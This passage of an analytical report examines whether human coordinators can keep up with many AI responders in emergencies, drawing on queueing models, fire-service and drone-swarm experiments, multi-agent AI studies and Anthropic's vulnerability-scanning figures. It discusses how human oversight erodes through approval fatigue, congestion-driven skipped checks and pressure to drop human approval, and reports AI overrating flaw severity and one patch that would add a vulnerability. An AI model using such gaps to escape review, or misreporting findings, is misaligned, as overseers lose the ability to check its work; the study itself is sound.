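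The formula also treats human time as fixed, but the queue suggests that it rises with the number of requests. Suppose the 20 human minutes consist of two decisions that take ten minutes each, including waiting, from a coordinator who gets 24 requests an hour. If faster responders raise that to 28.5 requests an hour, each decision takes 40 minutes. Making the responders ten times faster then cuts their own work from 80 minutes to 8, but the two decisions now take 80 minutes, so the whole response only falls from 100 minutes to 88. With slightly more requests, it would take longer than it did before.

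People can also use faster machines to do more in the same time instead of finishing sooner, as Liang notes. A detection service might read the records of every hospital in the region rather than two. The fivefold ceiling doesn't apply to that kind of gain, although a wider search will probably raise more questions for the coordinator.

### Ways to send people less work

The most direct remedy is to let the responders settle routine cases. If they refer one request in ten to a person, the load falls from 240 requests an hour to 24, which one person can handle. In response to the complaint that people slow AI systems down, *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes involving people only at critical decision points.

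But then nobody sees the other 216 decisions. If the responders get 1 percent of them wrong, about two mistakes an hour go unnoticed. The responders also have to identify the critical cases, and one that misreads a case may well class it as routine. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) adds that a rule for passing decisions to people has to leave them time to answer before the action becomes irreversible. Whoever writes such a rule needs to know how many people will be on duty.

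Liang doubts that this remedy can keep up as tasks grow. If a fixed fraction of decisions is novel, meaning that the agent can't infer what people would want, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision (from 0.84 units to 0.36 in one set of simulations), but doubling the task still doubles the effort. Liang concedes that this result follows largely from the assumptions, and that it would fail if agents could learn what people wanted during the task. The start of a new disease outbreak is about the worst case, since most of the decisions are novel.

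Coordinators can also decide similar requests in groups. At 240 an hour, ten requests arrive every two and a half minutes, so waiting for a group to fill adds little delay. If judging ten requests together takes five minutes instead of the twenty needed to judge them separately, three coordinators can do the work of ten. But they may miss a request that differs from the rest. For example, nine hospitals may really be short of a drug, while the tenth only appears to be because it entered its stock in boxes instead of courses.

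A coordinator who sets objectives makes even fewer decisions. She tells the supply service to keep three days' stock at every hospital and leaves the shipments to it. Approving actions in advance works on the same principle. But people often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want. Liang gives the example of telling an agent to use $10,000 to build an app that brings in $100,000 a year. The instruction seems complete until the agent proposes something legally dubious. Similarly, the supply service could meet its target for hospitals by taking all the stock from clinics.

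It may be possible to divide the problem into parts that seldom interact, for instance by giving each coordinator a district. Each coordinator then needs to know much less about what the others are doing. But the districts no longer share a queue, so the average time to a decision rises from 2.4 minutes back to ten, and one district's drugs may sit unused while another runs out. Matters that affect more than one district still have to go to someone higher up, as the captain's request to close the road did at the chemical warehouse.

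Software projects have a blunter method. *the final bottleneck*, a programmer's essay, describes Pi, a project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people. A coordinator can pause an analysis service in the same way, but the epidemic will continue.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives reasons to doubt two other obvious remedies. Hiring increases capacity at most in proportion to the number of people, while the load can compound. And if AI systems check the requests, someone has to check those systems, at least where a person is accountable for the result.

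### Whether separate services can compete

All of these remedies either hand decisions to machines or give up some of the speed. A rival who dropped human coordinators would not face this tradeoff. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed Drexler's services model with him over several months and remained unconvinced that it could compete with a single agent. Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything competitive.

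Part of his argument was that many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, drawn from conversations and reading, that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression and pass it to another that wrote the essay. He accepted that an advanced AI system might have separate modules. But he expected a system that learns its own arrangement to outperform one whose modules and connections people can understand, because people don't know the best arrangement. This had already happened on fairly simple tasks.

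Ngo also expected steady pressure to remove the people, because a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's strategy, or on another's execution of it, has no reason to be there. The services would then merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats, but saw little demand for unified agents because services working together would do the same jobs as well or better. Something would still have to allocate the services. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build that overseer out of limited services too, in which case they disagreed about how well it would compete.

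In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares this argument to an older one, Marx and Engels's prediction that firms would merge until a few giants ran everything. Economists have since studied why firms make some things and buy others. A firm tends to keep a task in-house if the task needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become enormous. Hanson complains that Drexler's critics ignored this history, along with the history of large software systems, which have always needed a good deal of internal structure.

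He also quotes two other readers of Drexler. Rohin Shah expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Peter McCluskey worried that if people have to check each part of a plan to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than with a unified agent. McCluskey couldn't think of a realistic case in which such a delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found this one close enough to be "unsettling".

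Emergencies are probably closer still. Hanson's test counts against separate services here, because decisions about supplies depend on this morning's genome results, and nobody can write a contract in March that covers everything that might happen by October. The strength of the objection also depends on the kind of emergency. An hour of human checking would have made no difference to WHO's months of delay over Ebola, but it matters a great deal with a flaw like the one in Log4j.

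Language models have changed both sides of this argument since 2019. They can pass each other ordinary text, so keeping the connections between systems readable to people has smaller drawbacks than Ngo feared. But the move to general models supports his point that separate services would duplicate each other's abilities. Even *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, which argues for systems that keep people involved, predicts that the best amount of human involvement will shrink as AI improves. None of these writers measured how much time or quality is lost by keeping connections readable.

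### Mistakes, tired people and requests that arrive together

The queue example assumes that the coordinator never makes a mistake. If one decision in twenty is wrong and takes another ten minutes to correct, the average request takes two and a half minutes of her time. At 24 requests an hour, she would then have no free time, instead of a fifth of each hour, and the queue would grow without limit.

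Bartolucci and Vivo's model includes errors of this kind. In one example, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of the drafts contain errors that the check misses and that take more time to repair later, so the AI route averages about 51 minutes. The occasional long repair also makes the work much less predictable. In the model, waits are longer with AI than without it, unless doing the work by hand would keep the team busy more than about 76 percent of the time.

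They also found that a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer reads only drafts whose chance of error is above a threshold, which rises with congestion. When risky drafts became more common in one of their examples, the threshold rose from 11 percent to 33 percent, so a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would go through unread. The reviewer in this model skips drafts to make the best use of limited time, not out of laziness or fatigue.

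Real reviewers get tired. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. For the coordinator, 70 percent is 21 requests an hour, so the load of 24 was already too high, and 240 requests would need twelve people instead of ten. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to them. In a simple queueing model, this would look like an improvement because the coordinator would get through requests faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can fail in this way long before anything visibly goes wrong.

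The assumption that requests arrive independently may be the least realistic for an emergency. If a power station fails and sixty requests arrive within five minutes, the coordinator has two hours of work, even if the average for the day is low. All sixty might need only one decision if somebody notices that they have the same cause, but none of these models includes the time it takes to notice. Requests could also arrive together because responders built on the same AI model raise the same false alarm.

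## Controlled experiments on people coordinating people and machines

In the queue model, a request takes the coordinator two minutes on average, however confusing the emergency is. Experiments can test how confusion affects people, because researchers can stage the same emergency several times and change only how people respond to it.

### Three ways to command the same fire

Officially, the most senior operational officer in the Dutch fire service commands a large incident from the moment of the alarm, even before reaching the scene. Reviews of real fires, however, repeatedly found that crews had attacked fires without instructions and that messages had bypassed the hierarchy. *Situational incident command in the Fire Service* (Hazebroek, van ’t Padje and colleagues, 2015) tested whether such deviations did any harm.

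On each of six days, 12 people from the fire service worked through three incidents in a simulator. Each group had eight crew commanders, two fire officers, a senior fire officer and an adviser on hazardous materials. They used joysticks to walk through a virtual world and gave orders to simulated crews, while observers recorded when each victim was rescued and when each hose was in use. Each group used one style of command all day. Under hierarchical command, the senior officer used the crews' reports to work out what was happening and sent orders down. Specialist command gave more influence to whoever understood the hazard. In what the researchers called swarming, crew commanders mostly chose their own tasks.

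One incident was a warehouse fire that threatened the building next door. Another was a fire at a plant that made ethylene oxide, a chemical most fire officers know little about. In the last, an illegal drug laboratory exploded while forensic staff were dismantling it, and many people needed rescue at once.

Swarming worked best after the explosion. The groups that used it rescued every victim in time, while the others, which tried to get an overview first, never did. Under hierarchical command, reinforcements several times waited 20 to 30 minutes for orders, although crews in the field urgently needed their help. By the time the officers had a complete picture, the incident had changed.

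Specialist command did best at the chemical plant. The only group that fully understood the problem and cooled the right equipment in the right order used this style. A swarming group also put out the fire and dealt with the toxic cloud. The other groups made a good first attack, but then failed to prepare for the cloud or retreated when it was dangerous to stop cooling.

The researchers had expected hierarchy to do best at the warehouse, the simplest of the three incidents. Swarming was faster there too, although this is the weakest result because a computer crashed during one of the hierarchical runs and data from another day were missing. Hierarchy did not come first in any of the three incidents. But the groups used it in a pure form, and the researchers note that real fire services apply it much more flexibly.

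More information might not have helped the officers. Hazebroek and colleagues cite an American experiment in which units with incomplete information outperformed units with detailed information, because the better-informed units lost time sorting and ranking what they had. A coordinator with forty AI responders could easily lose time in the same way.

The participants were also poor judges of their own performance. After the drug-laboratory incident, they rated the hierarchical and specialist responses above swarming, the opposite of the measured result. The observers' ratings were closer to that result. This is a reason to be cautious about practitioners' opinions of the Incident Command System.

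The participants were working firefighters who found the simulation realistic, which gives the experiment an advantage over studies of students at a screen. But only two groups tried each style of command, and no group tried more than one, so an unusually able group could make its style look good. The researchers accept that two more runs could have produced completely different results.

If the finding about waiting holds up, it is evidence against requiring a coordinator to approve each action in a fast emergency. It is weaker evidence about what should replace approval. Eight experienced crew commanders took over the decisions when the senior officer stopped giving detailed orders, but machines would take over if a coordinator stopped approving the actions of AI responders.

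### What stress does to officers

The same Dutch project measured stress in 41 male fire officers. Twenty-five had led at more than three large fires, and 16 had less experience. All of them wore heart monitors and stood on a platform that recorded their sway while they watched a series of pictures and a four-minute film of a worsening fire. The film raised the less experienced officers' heart rates more. These officers also reacted more strongly to unpleasant pictures unrelated to fire, as though they couldn't yet tell which threats mattered.

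Fifteen minutes later, the officers judged whether 40 statements about the film were true. The two groups scored about equally. Among the inexperienced officers, those whose heart rates had risen most in the first half of the film remembered its stressful moments less well. Among the experienced officers, a different sign of stress was associated with poorer memory of the calmer moments. The researchers suggest that experience helps officers concentrate on what matters, but they call this speculative. The experiment did not require officers to make operational decisions, and the experienced officers were also older.

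Ten officers then tried breathing exercises and other mindfulness techniques. Most thought the techniques useful, but the pilot had no comparison group and didn't measure the officers' decisions. One officer remembered to check his breathing while walking down to an incident, then forgot when he found that the casualty was a colleague.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Each operator in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation controlled four drones, and even then the time drones spent waiting for attention reduced the number an operator could manage. DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) sent much larger groups of real drones and ground robots through mock towns at US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used these exercises to study the workload of the people in command in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

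A commander could direct more than 100 vehicles, and in one particularly demanding exercise lasting several days, the commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the workload estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. The commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult heat and wind.

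One commander could control the swarm because they didn't steer the vehicles. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* describes a virtual-reality interface in which the commander picked a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre, and made minor adjustments. If a play sends twenty drones to look at a building from every side, the commander makes one decision and the software works out twenty routes. In terms of fan-out, the number of machines one person can control, a hundred vehicles carrying out five plays may be closer to five machines than to a hundred.

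"One person" also leaves out a good deal of human work. Another OFFSET team, whose system *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes, took part in five large field experiments and divided its people into five roles:

- The swarm commander followed the situation but did not directly command the swarm.
- The swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics for the vehicles.
- The swarm health engineer watched the communications network and the condition of individual vehicles.
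- The field operations officer supervised the people on the ground.
- The field support staff deployed and maintained the vehicles.

Anybody who plans staffing from the ratio of commanders to robots would need to count the other four roles as well.

The OFFSET trials are good evidence that a trained person can direct many machines outdoors, for much longer than a typical laboratory session. They are weaker evidence about an outbreak or a computer attack, because a swarm has one mission and another drone can often replace one that fails. The coordinator in the port city had four responders that produced different kinds of work, and two of them had based their proposals on incomplete evidence, a situation nobody could have written a play for beforehand. The overloaded minutes may also matter more in her job, since they would tend to come when several responders disagreed.

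The number of machines can also change during an emergency. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect workload in 34 people recruited online. Each watched a series of seven-second clips in which 4 to 24 coloured drones crossed a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

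When the swarm shrank by two drones between clips, people tended to report at least as much workload as if it had always been that size. When it grew by two, they reported the same or less. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. With jumps of eight drones, accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every decrease, but the effect on reported workload disappeared. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change prompts a mental reset. However, they had predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its normal level, and they counted the result as support even though the difference had shrunk.

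Seven seconds is very short for an emergency, and software would normally notice a missing drone. Still, the accuracy result is a reason to be careful about starting twenty more copies of a service at once. A coordinator may do better if the copies are added a few at a time, when the emergency allows it.

### Deciding with AI advice

In the experiments described so far, the machines did what people told them. A coordinator also has to decide whether to believe what an AI responder tells her, and many more experiments have studied this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

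Combinations of people and AI were compared with the better of the two working alone, so a combination could do worse than the AI and still do better than the person. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average difference as −0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small loss, but its statement that combinations did worse than "either working alone" is misleading.

Suppose a service gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a coordinator would get 75 right without it. She overrules it 20 times. In six of those cases she corrects a mistake, and in the other 14 she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Together they get 82 right, which is better than she would have done alone but worse than the service alone. To improve on the service, she would have to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

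MIT Sloan (2024) reported that the study's combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work, and that they worked better where people already outperformed the AI. People and AI may therefore do better at drafting a public warning together than at deciding whether to publish it. It would help to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better at the decision, but on the first day of a new disease nobody has a record of how well either makes it.

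Some of the losses could come from automation bias, if people accepted bad advice unchecked, or from the opposite habit of rejecting good advice, as the coordinator with 82 right answers did. An average score can't distinguish between the two. The coordinator would have raised her score to 90 by accepting all 100 recommendations, even though she would have contributed nothing.

Automation bias can also lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something that no system flagged, and these errors call for different safeguards. In the port city, a coordinator might make the first error by releasing all 6,000 courses of medicine because the supply service proposed it. She might make the second by never asking where the genome samples came from, because no service had flagged the question. Showing her the evidence behind each proposal might help with the bad advice, but it would do little about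 a fact that none of the services had.

AI summaries probably make the second kind of mistake more likely, because a coordinator who reads one page instead of forty reports can't see what the summary left out. Researchers could measure this by putting an important fact in one report, leaving it out of the summary, and counting how many coordinators go back to the original. The coordinators would need to work under time pressure, because almost anyone would read all forty reports if they had enough time.

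The meta-analysis can't establish how common this is. It covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can have used language models like today's. It also doesn't measure how well one person checks several agents working at the same time.

Experiments on advice usually need a right answer so that researchers can score the decisions. Some emergency decisions have one, such as whether a patient has Ebola. Whether to name the market does not, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much harm to the traders is acceptable. An experiment that gives the person and the AI the same information also removes one of the coordinator's main advantages, her ability to phone someone and learn something new.

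### When central direction helps AI agents

An AI system may or may not be good at the coordinator's job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing AI agents on six sets of tasks. In the first, a single agent did everything. The other four used teams. In one, a central agent assigned and checked the work; in another, the agents discussed the work with one another; a third combined a central agent with some discussion; and in the fourth, the agents worked independently and a program simply joined their results. The study tested 260 combinations of model, design and task, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

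The table shows the average share of tasks that three of these designs completed, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Task | One agent | Team with central direction | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

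Central direction helped a lot with financial analysis. One agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at the business's operations, and the central agent then combined their findings. Discussion between agents did almost as well on this task, at 61 percent, and was the best design for web research and office work, though only by a few points.

Every team did badly on the Minecraft tasks. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A centrally directed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing separately. The agents then had to tell each other things that a single agent would already have known. This fits Richard Ngo's objection to Drexler's model, that many tasks are hard to divide among separate services.

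Kim and colleagues gave every design the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had less computing than an agent working alone. That makes the comparison fair, but a government in an emergency might pay for more computing. The advantage of teams tended to disappear on tasks where one agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Better models reach that level on more tasks, and stronger models have since replaced those in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

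The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold under central direction. These numbers are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The central agent's checks seemed to catch some mistakes, particularly when an agent forgot a fact established earlier.

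In a smaller test on web research, teams with strong specialists and a weak central agent did better than the reverse, for all three companies' models. This is mildly encouraging for coordinators who know less than their specialists, although a weak language model isn't much like a human official.

An outbreak response involves both kinds of work. Separate responders can review laboratory results, hospital records and drug stocks, and someone can then combine their findings. It may be better for a single responder to trace one patient's contacts from start to finish, because each interview depends on the one before.

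*Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models* (2024) used a game closer to an emergency. It put teams of five AI defenders through Backdoors & Breaches, a game about responding to a cyberattack. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The study compared six kinds of team over 20 games each, including one with a leader and four ordinary members, one with a leader and four different specialists, and teams of equals. Twenty games are enough to identify a kind of team that nearly always fails, but a difference between 12 wins and 16 could easily be luck. A follow-up, *AutoBnB-RAG* (2025), let the agents look up technical documents or news-style accounts of earlier incidents during the game. Games like this can test whether agents can work out what an attacker did, but not whether a hospital would agree to disconnect its computers.

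### A commander, an auction and a bad radio

An opponent and an unreliable network make coordination harder. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) had four AI-controlled defenders protect an area from two or four AI-controlled intruders for 40 simulated seconds. They ran 900 episodes with three kinds of team, all using the same inexpensive model.

In one team, a commander assigned every defender's task. The second team used an auction, in which each defender calculated how suitable it was for each task and the best bid won. The language model could adjust the bids only by choosing among options the researchers had written in advance. Defenders in the third team calculated bids the same way but didn't compare them, so each took the task that suited it best.

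In episodes where no defender sent false reports, intruders got through 32 percent of the time against the commander, 29 percent against the independent defenders and 15 percent against the auction team. With a perfect network, the independent defenders duplicated each other's work in 68 percent of checks, often chasing the same intruder, while the auction team never duplicated work.

The commander hardly ever duplicated work either. It failed partly because it kept its defenders at their posts, sending them to look for intruders in only 16 of about 39,000 orders. It also relied on the network for every order. When the researchers limited radio range, only 61 percent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, and the share of episodes with a breach rose by 18 percentage points. The auction team's share didn't rise, and even fell slightly, because defenders that lost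 contact could still act on their own bids. False reports and bursts of lost messages also seemed to hurt the commander most, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the commander's weakness came from the model it used. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as commander, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes on a perfect network, down from 15. When one defender falsified its reports, intruders got through in 4 of 60, down from 22. The stronger commander did about as well as the auction team with the cheap model, so the first comparison doesn't show that central direction is bad in general.

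The auction also settles conflicts by a rule that people wrote beforehand, so neither a human coordinator nor a central machine agent has to make each decision. AI responders could divide up hospitals or infected computers in a similar way. But the rule can only be as good as the values people put into it, and it matters how much control the model has over those values. When Ullah and colleagues let the cheap model set the weights in the bids itself, intruders got through in 53 percent of episodes, up from 15 percent.

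### Machines compared only with machines

None of these studies of AI teams included a human coordinator. Kim and colleagues compared five designs made up entirely of AI agents, and the commander in the defence game and the leaders in the cyberattack game were also language models. The studies can show when a central AI agent does better than other arrangements of AI agents, but not whether it would do better than a person coordinating the same AI responders, which is the most important comparison for the proposal.

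It would also have been hard to put a person into the defence game, where each defender received a new decision every second. The AI commander couldn't have kept up either. The cheap model took a median of two seconds to answer and the stronger one nearly six, so the researchers paused the simulation while they waited. A fair comparison would run in real time, give the person and the AI the same reports and responders, and let both ask for information that wasn't in the reports. It would score the quality of their decisions as well as the time they took.

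Part of the defence experiment suggests why that last condition matters. Ullah and colleagues added birds and civilian drones to the airspace and gave the models a picture of every object. Then they replaced the pictures of the intruders with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds. The stronger model had ignored few intruders before this change. Afterwards it left them alone in about 60 percent of its decisions, even though some flew faster than any bird in the game could.

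The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions, warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. The stronger model went back to chasing most of them, and as a commander it ignored only 25 percent. The cheap commander still ignored 42 percent. Each kind of team ran only five episodes, so the exact figures are uncertain. A human coordinator could add that warning in seconds, but the researchers already knew about the disguise, and in a real attack somebody would first have to suspect it.

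## Field observation of AI services under human coordinators

In 2026, people began to coordinate AI responders on a large scale outside the laboratory in one field, the search for software flaws. One of the companies involved publishes figures for most of the steps.

### From a candidate to a patch

Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. It considered one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, too easy to misuse to release publicly. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These partners search their own code, while Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports that work on a public dashboard.

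A scan produces candidates, which may be crashes that the model has caused or only hypotheses about weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Most candidates then wait for analysts at six outside security firms that Anthropic has engaged. The analysts reproduce the fault, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the project's maintainers, the people, many of them volunteers, who look after its code. Other candidates go straight to the maintainers, some of whom have asked for unreviewed findings. Both routes then follow the usual steps of coordinated disclosure, normally with 90 days before publication.

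The dashboard of 2 November 2026 gives these totals:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm judged it valid | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The rows don't form a single sequence, because reports reach maintainers by two routes. The firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 findings sent to maintainers. The other 3,225 went out directly, without that check, so some of them may be false alarms. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings that had not gone out by their route. Somebody had already reported some of these flaws, but Anthropic says that many confirmed findings were waiting only because of limited capacity.

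The firms reviewed about one candidate in six and judged 94 percent of those valid. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the valid share of the unreviewed candidates may be higher or lower.

### Whether people are the bottleneck

Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step". In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

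At that point maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws. By November, reports had roughly tripled and patches had risen more than sixfold. Maintainers were patching faster, but in that time they received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day, so the number of unpatched reports grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

This looks like the overloaded coordinator in the queue model, but an unpatched report isn't always waiting for a person. Many reports were only a few weeks old. Maintainers may also have decided that a flaw was not worth fixing, or fixed it without an announcement. Anthropic uses Claude to look for unannounced patches and probably misses some. Three of the totals fell from October to November because Anthropic discovered that many of its reports duplicated each other and stopped counting the duplicates. If the May total also contained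 duplicates, the published figures understate the growth in reports.

These figures also come from Anthropic and describe its own product. The company has little reason to understate how many patches have come out. But a shortage of people is a convenient explanation for the delay, because Anthropic's models produced the reports and this explanation blames others.

Repairs apparently go faster where a company has its own engineers, as expected if a shortage of people is slowing them down elsewhere. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool it sells to companies for scanning their own code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The comparison with open-source projects is loose, because Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the companies found or how hard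 they were to fix.

Companies that patch their own code still need people to check and test the fixes. But the people who find a flaw work for the same employer as the people who fix it, so they don't have to agree on a publication date with strangers or persuade anyone that the flaw matters. Some of the delay in fixing open-source software may therefore come from coordination between organizations, and adding engineers wouldn't remove that part.

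Taking people out of one step also tends to move the queue to the next one. When Anthropic sends a candidate flaw directly to a project, it saves time for an analyst at a security firm, but a maintainer, who may be working unpaid in the evening, then has to find out whether the flaw is real.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund to help maintainers secure their projects, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations. The fund consists of credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use them to draft patches but not to pay a second maintainer to review them, although TNW (2026), a technology news site, thought the fund was aimed at the real bottleneck.

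### What the reports look like to a maintainer

OpenSSL software encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and has received as many as 70 a month so far in 2026, according to an article from the project in Infosecurity Magazine. Over twelve months the project received a little more than 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published CVE entry. Somebody still had to read the other nine in ten, reproduce them where possible and answer them. Rejecting a report can take longer than accepting it, because showing that nobody can exploit a fault is often harder than showing that somebody can.

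If each report took an expert one working day, nine reports a month would take less than half of one person's time, and 70 would need more than three people. The actual time per report surely varies a good deal, and that variation makes the queue longer.

The nine in ten may still have been useful. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, an account by a team that searches OpenSSL's code with AI, says that the project issues CVEs conservatively and fixes many problems quietly.

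Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that hundreds of other programs use. The project used to pay for reports of flaws, but it stopped on 1 February 2026 because so many of them were AI-written junk. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had gone by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI, and maintainers were confirming 15 or 16 percent as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI tools became common. The better reports were harder on the team in one respect, because maintainers can often dismiss junk at a glance but have to read a detailed and plausible report properly. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day and that his wife had become concerned about his working hours.

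Other projects added people to handle the reports. The Linux kernel's security list brought in more maintainers after reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day by April 2026. Most of these reports were correct, according to the developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026). Different people using different tools also began to report the same flaws, and this happened daily. Part of the new work was therefore recognizing duplicates, which a machine could probably do.

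The surge in reported vulnerabilities may not last. wolfSSL (2026), which makes another encryption library, went from 8 CVEs in one release to 15 and then 22, but it wrote that its rate of discovery was starting to fall as AI tools cleared out the easier flaws. It now uses such tools to check code before release. OpenSSL's maintainers also call on an AI reviewer to check proposed changes, according to AISLE, the company that supplies it. If these checks keep new flaws out, the overload is partly a backlog of old mistakes that people only have to clear once. The overload hadn't ended by the autumn, however. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl release planned for 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. By November the project had confirmed 81 for the year, although in April he had expected about 50.

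### Ninety-four percent valid, eleven percent confirmed

Early on 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, which curl had joined a few days before, sent the maintainers 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Stenberg entered them in the project's public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. According to his *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was also wrong, and more worrying, because its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

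Eleven percent seems to contradict the 94 percent on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the maintainers will never fix it. By that standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports were valid, or 91 percent. The models were nearly always right that something was wrong with the code. They were usually wrong, in the maintainers' opinion, that it mattered. (Curl had also recently raised its own bar for calling something a vulnerability.)

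People have overruled the models most on severity. By May the outside firms, with Anthropic doing a few itself, had reviewed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with the rating in 62 percent of cases. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' where both existed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that high.

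Garrity concludes that Claude overestimates severity. The figures are consistent with this but don't quite establish it. Anthropic picks findings for review and reporting largely because they look serious. If the ratings contain random errors, many findings at the top of the list will have been rated too high by chance, and a second review will lower the ratings there on average even if the model has no general tendency to exaggerate. To tell these explanations apart, someone also has to check findings that the model rated low. The curl reports are a small check of this kind, because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low. The maintainers raised none of them and dismissed 40. This is better evidence of exaggeration than the larger comparison.

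Garrity also examined Anthropic's disclosure ledger. When Anthropic records a finding there, it keeps the details secret but publishes a hash, a code computed from them. Once it publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again to confirm that they haven't been changed. After an update in late August, the dashboard showed 421 flaws as patched by maintainers, but Garrity could count only 202 as fixed in the ledger. Eighteen of the published findings had already been fixed when Anthropic reported them, so analysts and maintainers had spent time on them unnecessarily. This will happen more often the longer findings wait for a person.

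He doubted Anthropic's accuracy figure partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is a weaker point because Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when the finding repeats a known issue or when editing the details produces a new hash. The gap between 421 and 202 is harder to explain, and it makes the exact patch counts less certain than they look.

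### CERT-EU's team of agents

At Anthropic, the models search and people do most of the joining. Some response teams have started to automate parts of the joining too.

CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU institutions, built a set of AI agents to test software for weaknesses. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) describes a sequence modelled on a professional penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The agents study the target and its source code, look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, write repairs and produce a report. Each agent specializes in one kind of vulnerability and can choose how to investigate it. All the agents write their findings to a shared knowledge base, so each can use what the others have found.

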